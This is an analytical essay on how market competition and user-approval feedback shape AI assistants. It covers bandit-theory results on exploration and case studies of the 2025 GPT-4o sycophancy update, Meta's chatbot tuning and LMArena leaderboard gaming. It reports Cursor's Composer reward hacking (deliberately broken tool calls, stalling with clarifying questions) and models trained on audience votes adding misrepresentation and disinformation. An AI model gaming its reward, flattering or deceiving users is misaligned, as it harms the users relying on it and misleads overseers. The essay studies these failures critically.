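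This doesn't contradict the HardMax theorem, because "greedy" means something different in the two results. A model that uses style B in 1% of answers offers 0.5988, so under HardMax it would lose every user to a rival that always uses style A. But if the worse-looking firm still got one user in a hundred, the model that varies its answers would look better than its rival after about 100 arrivals.

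The guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because Wu and colleagues measure regret against the best model that stays close to the reference. With $\eta = 5$, that model uses style B in only a third of its answers, even after learning that B satisfies 90% of users and A only 60%. It has zero regret by this measure, but it satisfies only 70% of users on average, while always using B would satisfy 90%. A larger $\eta$ would fix this, but the limit on regret is proportional to $e^{\eta}$, which is about 150 for $\eta = 5$ and 485 million for $\eta = 20$. In each round, the learner also shows a second answer from the reference model for comparison. The regret formula leaves out the quality of that answer, although a bad one would affect a live user who had to read both.

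In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) judges the learner only by the answer it ranks highest. Total regret then stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues. The learner can also work entirely from comparisons between the reference model's answers, and its expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. Paid raters could supply these comparisons, so live users would not have to take part. The proof assumes that the best answer to each request is better than every alternative by some minimum margin. This assumption is hard to satisfy in ordinary writing, where changing one word often makes no difference to the reader.

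Kang also points out that such training only changes how often the model gives answers that the reference model could already give, and can't introduce new ones.

Pretraining on a large amount of text already teaches a model to avoid most bad answers, so its experiments should harm users less than those of a learner that starts from nothing. In the simulations by Aridor and colleagues, a longer warm start reversed the result on heavy-tailed problems, because the exploring firm got past its worst answers before users could leave. But both firms have pretrained models, and the theorem already assumes that both know the odds for every style, so pretraining doesn't give the explorer an advantage over a greedy rival.

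### How training can remove the variety

Training that relies on varied answers also makes them less varied. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) warns that training can steer a model away too early from kinds of answers it has hardly tried, some of which may be very good. If a rare style looks slightly worse than the usual one, training makes it rarer, and the firm has fewer chances to discover that it misjudged the style.

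How serious this is depends on whether the reference model stays fixed, as it does in the proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Kang. Suppose an unfamiliar style appears in one answer in 100,000, each round of training uses 10,000 answers, and the firm's estimate for the style is 0.12 lower than its estimate for the usual one. With $\eta = 5$, training multiplies the style's share by about 0.55.

If every round starts from the same reference model, the share falls once and then stays constant. The style has about a 5.5% chance of appearing in each round, so the firm should see it after about 18 rounds on average. If each round instead starts from the model the last round produced, the share almost halves every time, and the chance that the style ever appears is only about 20%, however long the firm keeps training.

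Zhang's method explores deliberately by giving a bonus to kinds of answer whose quality is uncertain. It outperformed strong alternatives on several benchmarks, but if live users supply the feedback, they again get the uncertain answers.

### When varied users do the exploring

Differences between users can also replace exploration. Suppose an assistant can answer briefly or in detail, and satisfaction with each style changes linearly with the user's expertise. A greedy firm gives experts brief answers and beginners detailed ones. Because some experts know more than others, the firm can see how satisfaction with brief answers changes with expertise. It can then extend that trend to beginners and work out whether any of them would prefer brief answers, without giving anyone an answer it expects to be worse.

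Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that the regret of greedy learning can grow at the slowest possible rate in such cases. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires that each option keeps getting a varied group of users, however the firm's current estimates divide them. The full guarantee covers only two options. With more than two, greedy learning succeeds only with some probability, because one option may look second-best for every user and never be chosen.

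Bastani and colleagues also propose a compromise called Greedy-First. The firm starts out greedy and regularly checks whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. It begins to explore only if they aren't. In practice, greedy learning often does well. They cite an experiment by Bietti and colleagues in which the greedy algorithm beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

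Even slight variation can be enough. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018) lets an adversary choose the users' characteristics and then adds a little random noise of size $\sigma$. If a single formula with $d$ unknown numbers predicts satisfaction with every option, regret after $T$ rounds is at most about

$$\frac{\sqrt{Td}}{\sigma^2}.$$

Halving the noise makes this limit four times as large. If each option has its own formula, a greedy learner must also start with a few observations of every option. Raters or staff could provide these before launch.

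For problems with finitely many possibilities, Slivkins and colleagues found exactly when greedy learning succeeds and when it fails. It fails if there is a "decoy", a possible state of the world in which the option that is actually inferior would be the best one and would give the same results the firm is seeing. In the A/B example, the decoy is the state in which style B is the bad kind. Style A would then be the best choice and would still satisfy 60% of users, so results from A can't rule this state out. A greedy firm therefore stays with A even when B is the good kind.

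The decoy would disappear if the firm knew that the two styles' satisfaction rates always add up to 150%, because it could then infer from A's 60% that B satisfies 90% of users. When no decoy exists, almost any sensible algorithm succeeds, so users lose little if competition forces firms to be greedy. Greedy learning can get stuck forever if there is a decoy, but Slivkins and colleagues note that the chance of this may be very small.

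These results are consistent with the HardMax theorem, since both firms still end up greedy, but they affect whether greedy learning harms users. Assistants meet two of the conditions that favour greedy learning: their users are extremely varied, and what a model learns from one request changes its answers to others. But no simple formula connects a request and an answer to the user's satisfaction. Slivkins and colleagues also give an example in which one option has a feature that no other option shares. However much users differ, the firm can't learn about that feature from their reactions to the other options, so it has to try the option itself.

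### Small tests and large releases

A firm that has to use live users can limit the trial to a small share of them in an A/B test. The smaller the difference it wants to detect, the more users it needs. Style B is either far better or far worse than A, so a few dozen answers would be enough to show which. Real improvements are often much smaller. To tell a satisfaction rate of 61% from one of 60%, with the usual allowances for error, a firm needs about 38,000 users in each group if each user gives one reaction.

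For a firm with 100 million users, that is about 0.04% of them. Even if each user in the trial lost 0.12 satisfactory answers, the average over all users would fall by less than 0.0001. A firm with 50,000 users couldn't fill both groups, and would have to wait for each user to react several times. Small tests therefore make exploration nearly harmless for a large firm but not for a small one. As in the 100-user market, the larger firm can experiment with less harm to its users, but it also has less need to experiment.

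Under strict HardMax, a firm can't sustain exploration even with small tests, because a loss of just 0.0001 drives users to a greedy rival. It can if some users choose at random. The firm then behaves like the copies in the market with random users, which beat a more exploratory rival by exploring less often. The theory therefore predicts small tests in competitive markets, rather than none.

In the bandit model, a firm learns from each user before the next one arrives, but a real firm collects data for hours or months and then trains a new version. Losing users therefore doesn't lower the quality of its answers until the next version comes out, and by then some of those users may have come back. If a firm trains every three months and loses half its users for one month, it has a sixth less data for the next version. Its estimates are then only about 10% less precise, so a death spiral would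 start slowly.

Longer tasks have the opposite effect. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's agent currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to work alone for longer and return to the user every few hours or less often. The firm would then get fewer reactions, but each should be clearer because the user is judging a finished piece of work. A failed experiment also does more harm if it wastes a user's afternoon than if it spoils one suggestion. Longer tasks therefore make extra attempts on a saved copy more attractive, as long as the firm can copy everything the task involves.

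### Changing tastes and reacting rivals

The proofs assume that the best style stays the best, but people's tastes change, new kinds of request appear, and a style that suited one version of a model may not suit the next. A firm then has to keep exploring, so its losses from exploration never end.

Exploring wins a firm more users than its greedy rival only if a discovery stays useful for longer than it took to make. In the A/B example, suppose that B's quality is redrawn from time to time and both firms then have to start again. If the worse-looking firm gets one user in ten, the explorer falls behind for the first seven users after each change and leads from the eighth, so it serves more users overall only if more than 14 arrive between changes. If the worse-looking firm gets one user in a hundred, that threshold rises to 138. Real assistants serve far more people than that between changes,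 but they may also need many thousands of reactions to find a better style.

Change also helps a firm that has fallen behind, because its rival's old data loses value and the gap between them can close. Bastani and colleagues mention research on pricing in which shifts in demand gave greedy sellers enough variety to learn from. Change could therefore either strengthen or weaken the theorem's result.

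The theorem also assumes that each firm chooses its algorithm once and never reacts to the other. Aridor and colleagues point out that reacting is difficult in practice, and that an algorithm that responded automatically to changes in market share might draw the wrong conclusion, because market share can change for reasons unrelated to the firm's experiments. But they suggest that managers could use these changes to decide how much to explore.

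A firm that is free to react can stop a trial when users start to leave. OpenAI did something similar when it withdrew its April 2025 update within days. Stopping early limits the damage from a failed experiment to a short period, whereas the firm in the theorem loses all its users because it has committed to a plan.

But the ability to react doesn't give rivals a reason to explore together. If they care only about their shares of a fixed number of users, one firm can gain only what the other loses. An understanding that both will try new styles would then benefit users but not the firms as a pair. It could work only if better answers also brought in more users or more money overall.

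### What only real people can show

Tone is hard to test without live users. A rater who reads a blunt reply to a stranger's question doesn't feel what the stranger would have felt, and a simulated user can predict reactions only from past conversations. A firm can use raters and simulated users to rule out tones that nearly everyone dislikes, but it needs real conversations to choose among the rest.

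Long-term effects are even harder to test. Suppose a firm wants to know whether students learn more when the assistant gives hints instead of answers. It can use raters and simulators to find out which reply looks better today, but it needs real students to find out what they remember in six months. A small A/B test limits how many students get the worse version, but it has to run for the full six months. The firm can complete at most two such tests a year if it runs them one after the other. Its students may also leave for a rival that gives them the answers. If some of them use a second assistant, the firm will struggle to tell which one had the effect.

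A firm that builds a new kind of product, such as the first assistant that could negotiate a bill or manage an inbox, has no past conversations that show how people react to it. Staff and volunteers can find the obvious faults. But such an assistant also deals with other people, such as a user's landlord or employer, and the firm can't undo what it did to them and try again. The first users have to bear that risk, so the firm needs people who are willing to try a product that may be worse than what they already have.

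## When feedback rewards the wrong thing

In the bandit models, a firm that tries a new style sees directly how much the user benefits and treats that benefit as the reward. A real firm sees a thumbs-up, a kept edit or a return visit, and may never learn whether its advice helped. If people approve of answers that don't help them, a firm that learns faster can do them more harm. Competition might then harm users more by speeding up the search for answers that win approval than by stopping exploration.

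### Candid and flattering answers

Suppose that an assistant can answer in either of two styles.

| Style | Users who approve | Average benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 60% | 0.7 |
| Flattering | 80% | 0.4 |

The firm starts out candid. It has never tried flattery and expects 48% of users to approve of flattery. A greedy firm therefore stays candid, and each user gets a benefit of 0.7. An exploring firm tries flattery, sees that 80% of users approve, and adopts it, so each user gets 0.4 from then on. Exploration has reduced the benefit by 0.3 per user, or about 300 units over 1,000 users, while the approval rate the firm records has risen sharply.

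In the A/B example, the pressure to be greedy left each user 0.12 worse off. Here the same pressure would protect users, but only because the firm happened to start out candid. A greedy firm that started out flattering would see its 80% approval and have no reason to try anything else.

Whether exploration helps depends on how approval correlates with benefit across the styles a firm might try. Suppose both follow bell curves, and the firm tries ten styles and keeps the one with the highest approval. If the correlation is 0.3, the chosen style will on average benefit users 0.46 standard deviations more than a typical style. If it is −0.3, the chosen style will on average benefit them 0.46 standard deviations less. The correlation is probably positive for code, because users soon delete code that doesn't run. For advice about a quarrel or a business plan, the correlation is harder to guess.

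### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that went wrong in much this way. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

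OpenAI saw only weak warning signs before the launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI went with the test results over the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

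The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same thing that the training had rewarded. A firm that tested flattery this way would see 80% approval against 60% and release it. The testers were more likely to catch the problem because they judged the answers against OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

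OpenAI released several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the thumbs data. The episode also doesn't show that competition was to blame. OpenAI's account doesn't mention rivals, and a monopolist with the same signals and tests could have made the same mistake.

### Loopholes in live training

Reward hacking means that a model scores well without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from the live training of Composer, Cursor's coding agent.

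Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer made a broken tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file, so the model was never penalized for one. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail. If Composer had been trained with the simplified rewards for Cursor's Tab feature, a broken call would have scored zero, which is better than the expected score of a real attempt when the chance of success is below 25%. Staying silent in those cases was right for Tab, but a user who asks Composer to fix a bug gets nothing from a broken call. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

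The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking, and its rate of editing would have collapsed without a fix. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

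Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has more loopholes to exploit in live training but more trouble getting away with it, because people with work to finish complain, whereas a simulation just records a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is correct, but the difficulty is making the reward capture what users want. A programmer soon finds out that a program doesn't work, but someone who has been told that a poor business plan is brilliant may not find out for a year, and has no reason to complain until then.

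Meta's chatbot characters have the same difficulty, since a conversation produces no program that can be tested. Nie and colleagues found that their models for predicting thumbs-up reactions favoured long answers over clarifying questions, the opposite of Composer's bias. Users tended to react to the final answer rather than the earlier questions. They also often reacted at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. The models therefore learned to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this to ChatGPT's problem and give it as one reason for not training directly on these models.

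Meta measured tone but did not measure flattery directly. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% over the fifteen versions, though a cheerful reply isn't necessarily a flattering one. Users gained in other ways, with preachy replies falling from about 25% to under 18% and needless refusals in users' own conversations from over 20% to under 5%.

Emoji use is a clearer side effect. It jumped in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 increased depth, Meta's measure of how much people used the characters, by 18.2%, so Meta had no engagement-based reason to cut back on emojis. It did so only after version 12 reduced depth. In one experiment, emojis were hidden from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

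Version 12 also gave Meta a way to detect such problems. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, but on internal conversations in only 43.7%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that training has gone too far.

Approval is not always this misleading. Liu and colleagues found little sign that users punished models for refusing requests, although users sometimes praised models for going along with harmful ones. In two collections of chat logs, refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as before praise. If users punished models mainly for refusing, their feedback would teach the models to comply with everything.

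### What a rival adds

In the example with candid and flattering answers, we can separate the harm caused by the signal from the harm caused by competition. The table gives the average long-run benefit per user. With two firms, all users pick the better one, as under HardMax, but "better" can mean either higher approval or higher benefit.

| Market | Users choose by approval | Users choose by benefit |
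|---|---|---|
| One firm that learns from approval | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same firm with a candid rival | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| One firm that measures benefit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The same firm with a flattering rival | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In the first row, the feedback signal causes all the harm, because the firm adopts flattery without pressure from a rival. The second row shows that competition can undo that harm if users recognise what is good for them. Competition causes harm of its own only in the last row, where users choose by approval. There, the firm knows that flattery is bad for users, but it loses all of them if it stays candid.

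The result is weaker if users respond more gradually to differences in approval. Suppose again that a firm's chance of getting a user is one half plus half of its lead, this time its lead in approval. The flattering firm then gets 60% of users and the candid firm 40%, for an average benefit of 0.52. A firm that stays candid loses a fifth of the users it would have had in an even split, whereas a monopolist would lose none.

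To blame competition, we need evidence that having rivals makes firms flatter users more, not just evidence that a model gets worse when a firm trains it on approval.

### Models that train to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each commented on the messages and picked one. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning message. A second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

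El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and stories, and had GPT-4o check their messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage of messages with each kind of harm before and after training with text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
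| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation rose by three or four pitches out of 1,024 for each model.

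The headline figures in the paper's summary are also hard to interpret together, because the 6.3% rise in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing come from different training methods. With one method, Llama won 6.3 percentage points more of the comparisons and misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. With text feedback, it won 5.9 points more and misrepresentation rose by 14.0%.

Deception doesn't seem to have been necessary for winning. After training, Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but won only about half a percentage point more often. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19% and 18% relative to their original rates, but disinformation in campaign statements didn't change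 and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

When real people were asked which product description would make them more likely to buy, they chose the one from Llama's trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows that the training made the pitches more appealing, but not that false claims were the reason. A simulated buyer also can't look up a product or send it back. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check claims and punish false ones, which might reduce the harm.

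The paper presents this as a result about competition, but both messages in each training comparison came from the same model. A seller with no competitors could train its model the same way, by testing pairs of advertisements on its customers and keeping the more popular ones. The experiment is therefore evidence about the feedback signal, but it doesn't test the effect of a rival.

### Tuning models to a leaderboard

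Competition may act more directly through public rankings, since a firm without rivals gains little from coming first. LMArena publishes a widely followed ranking based on people's votes between answers from two unnamed models. Voters approve an answer before they have had much chance to find out whether it is useful.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data on two million of these comparisons and found that some firms tested many unreleased versions of a model at once, then published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before its Llama 4 release. This is exploration with votes as the reward. The firm loses almost no users, because the people who see the bad answers aren't its own customers, but it can end up choosing whatever style voters like best.

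Picking the version with the highest score rewards luck as well as real differences. If luck moves each score by about 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions will look about 20 points better than it is, on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

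LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. It argued that the effect of luck fades as new votes come in, leaving a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had suggested much larger boosts, but these came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores. It also gives a boost of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another, although testing more versions should give a larger boost.

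Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog, thought LMArena's first reply missed the main point, which is that a firm that can quietly drop its bad scores has a strong incentive to game the ranking. LMArena has since said that if more than ten versions were in testing at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until that model has 2,000 new votes.

Lucky scores mislead people who rely on the ranking but don't make the answers worse, whereas training a model to please voters could. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same model three times, with different shares of LMArena data in the training set. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from LMArena, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

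| Share of LMArena data | Wins against a Llama model on ArenaHard | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, because the large gain on ArenaHard didn't carry over to MMLU. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't establish a gain with human voters. It matters more to users whether the model got worse at anything, and a drop of 0.6 points on MMLU is weak evidence that it did. The model may simply have learned to handle the kind of request people send to LMArena. Neither test measures whether the answers helped anyone. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the ranking and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in it.

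### How much flattery do users want?

In the table of markets, competition itself caused harm only when users chose by approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggests that many do. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again than people who talked to a less sycophantic one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, possibly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

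Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. About 1,500 Americans made decisions in ten of thirty tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then talked for about three minutes to a chatbot, either one modelled on ordinary consumer products or one instructed to be more supportive. In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% in the more supportive one.

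Participants slightly preferred the ordinary version. They rated the more supportive one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. They cared more about which model they were using. Demand was 5.6 points higher for GPT-5.2 than for the older GPT-4o.

The two studies are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a version less sycophantic than the ordinary one, so their participants might have liked that even less. They suggest that companies may already have found the level that users prefer. But that level isn't necessarily best for users.

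Ordinary flattery did little harm in this experiment. Compared with no chatbot, the ordinary version brought people with opposing leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made their answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. The more supportive version had no clear effect in either direction. Flattery seems to have reduced the value of the chatbot's information without making the chatbot worse than having no chatbot. This may not hold for a long series of conversations about a personal subject, such as someone's marriage.

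Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for evidence that firms were competing to flatter users. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. On average, every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, but sycophancy had shown no significant trend since 2024. If competition were pushing firms towards more flattery, we would expect an increase. Competition may still have pushed them to the present level before 2024, or be keeping them there.

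### Flattery as a way to look reliable

A company may have a reason to flatter users even if they don't enjoy it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company whose assistant is less reliable on some topic than advertised. The company wants users to believe the advertising, since they could otherwise go to a competitor.

Suppose a user expects a repair to cost $100, while the assistant's evidence points to $140. An assistant with weak evidence should stay close to the user's expectation and answer, say, $120, while one with strong evidence should answer $132. An answer far from the user's expectation is therefore a sign of reliability, and if nobody checks, the weaker assistant gains by exaggerating. With these numbers, it does best by always moving about 26% further from the user's expectation than it should, so it answers $125 instead of $120.

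The possibility of checking can reverse this. Let $T$ be the distance between the assistant's honest estimate and the user's expectation, $r(T)$ the distance it reports, and $\alpha$ the chance that the user checks. The company's average loss of trust is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_r \,\|\, P_H) + D_0\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha] + \frac{1}{2v_H}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,(r(T)-T)^2\right].$$

The first term measures how far the assistant's usual spread of answers, $Q_r$, differs from the advertised assistant's, $P_H$, and favours exaggeration. The second is the penalty for being checked, which arises because even a weaker assistant's honest answers are further from the truth on average. This penalty is $D_0$ per check, or about 0.29 on the log-odds scale with the numbers above. The third term penalises distortions that a check would reveal. Here $v_H$ is the uncertainty that remains in the advertised assistant's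 answers.

If users check every answer equally often, the company still exaggerates, though less. Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company's best policy is to move some answers towards what the user already believes. Those answers are sycophantic even though their model contains no reward for agreement.

The theory would explain why sycophancy varies between topics. The paper cites a study in which models gave in to a user's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. But the theory includes only one company, so it can't show whether adding a competitor would make the problem worse. A monopolist would have the same incentive if its users might give up on assistants altogether.

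### When users notice

Users can punish flattery once they recognise it, as the speed of OpenAI's reversal in 2025 suggests. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users who noticed ChatGPT flattering them stopped having conversations with it and used it only for practical tasks. Many believed that OpenAI had made it agreeable to keep people engaged. These are the views of people who noticed the flattery, so we can't infer how many users didn't.

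The share of users who notice flattery matters a lot. Suppose that each month 5% of a candid firm's users move to a flattering rival because they like its answers better, and 20% of the rival's users notice the flattery and move back. In the long run, the flattering firm ends up with 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, of the users, and the average benefit is 0.64. If only 2% notice each month, it ends up with 71% of the users and the average benefit falls to 0.49. Without a rival, people who notice can only put up with the flattery or stop using the assistant. Competition therefore protects users as long as at least one firm stays candid. The finding that all 102 models were sycophantic suggests a fully candid firm may be hard to find.

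Firms can also measure something closer to benefit than a click. Cursor counts edits that are still in the code later, which is more informative than whether the user first accepted them. But waiting longer doesn't help if the measure is still a form of approval. Counting return visits a month later would not expose flattery if people come back because they enjoy being flattered. A better measure might be whether a student passes an exam, or whether a user still thinks after six months that the advice was good. A monopolist could wait for such results more safely than a firm whose users can leave in the meantime.

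But a monopolist may not want to. If it sells advertising, it earns more when people chat longer, and Meta's measures of engagement would be just as useful to it without a rival. If it charges captive users a flat subscription, it has no more reason to flatter them than to help them.

To find out how much harm competition adds, researchers would have to compare firms that use similar feedback but face different amounts of competition. They could regularly send Conlon and Schwardmann's opening messages to an assistant before and after a strong rival enters its market. If the assistant became more flattering than similar assistants whose markets hadn't changed, competition would be a likely cause. A firm could test this more directly with its own data by checking whether the users it loses to rivals are mostly those who got candid answers they didn't like.
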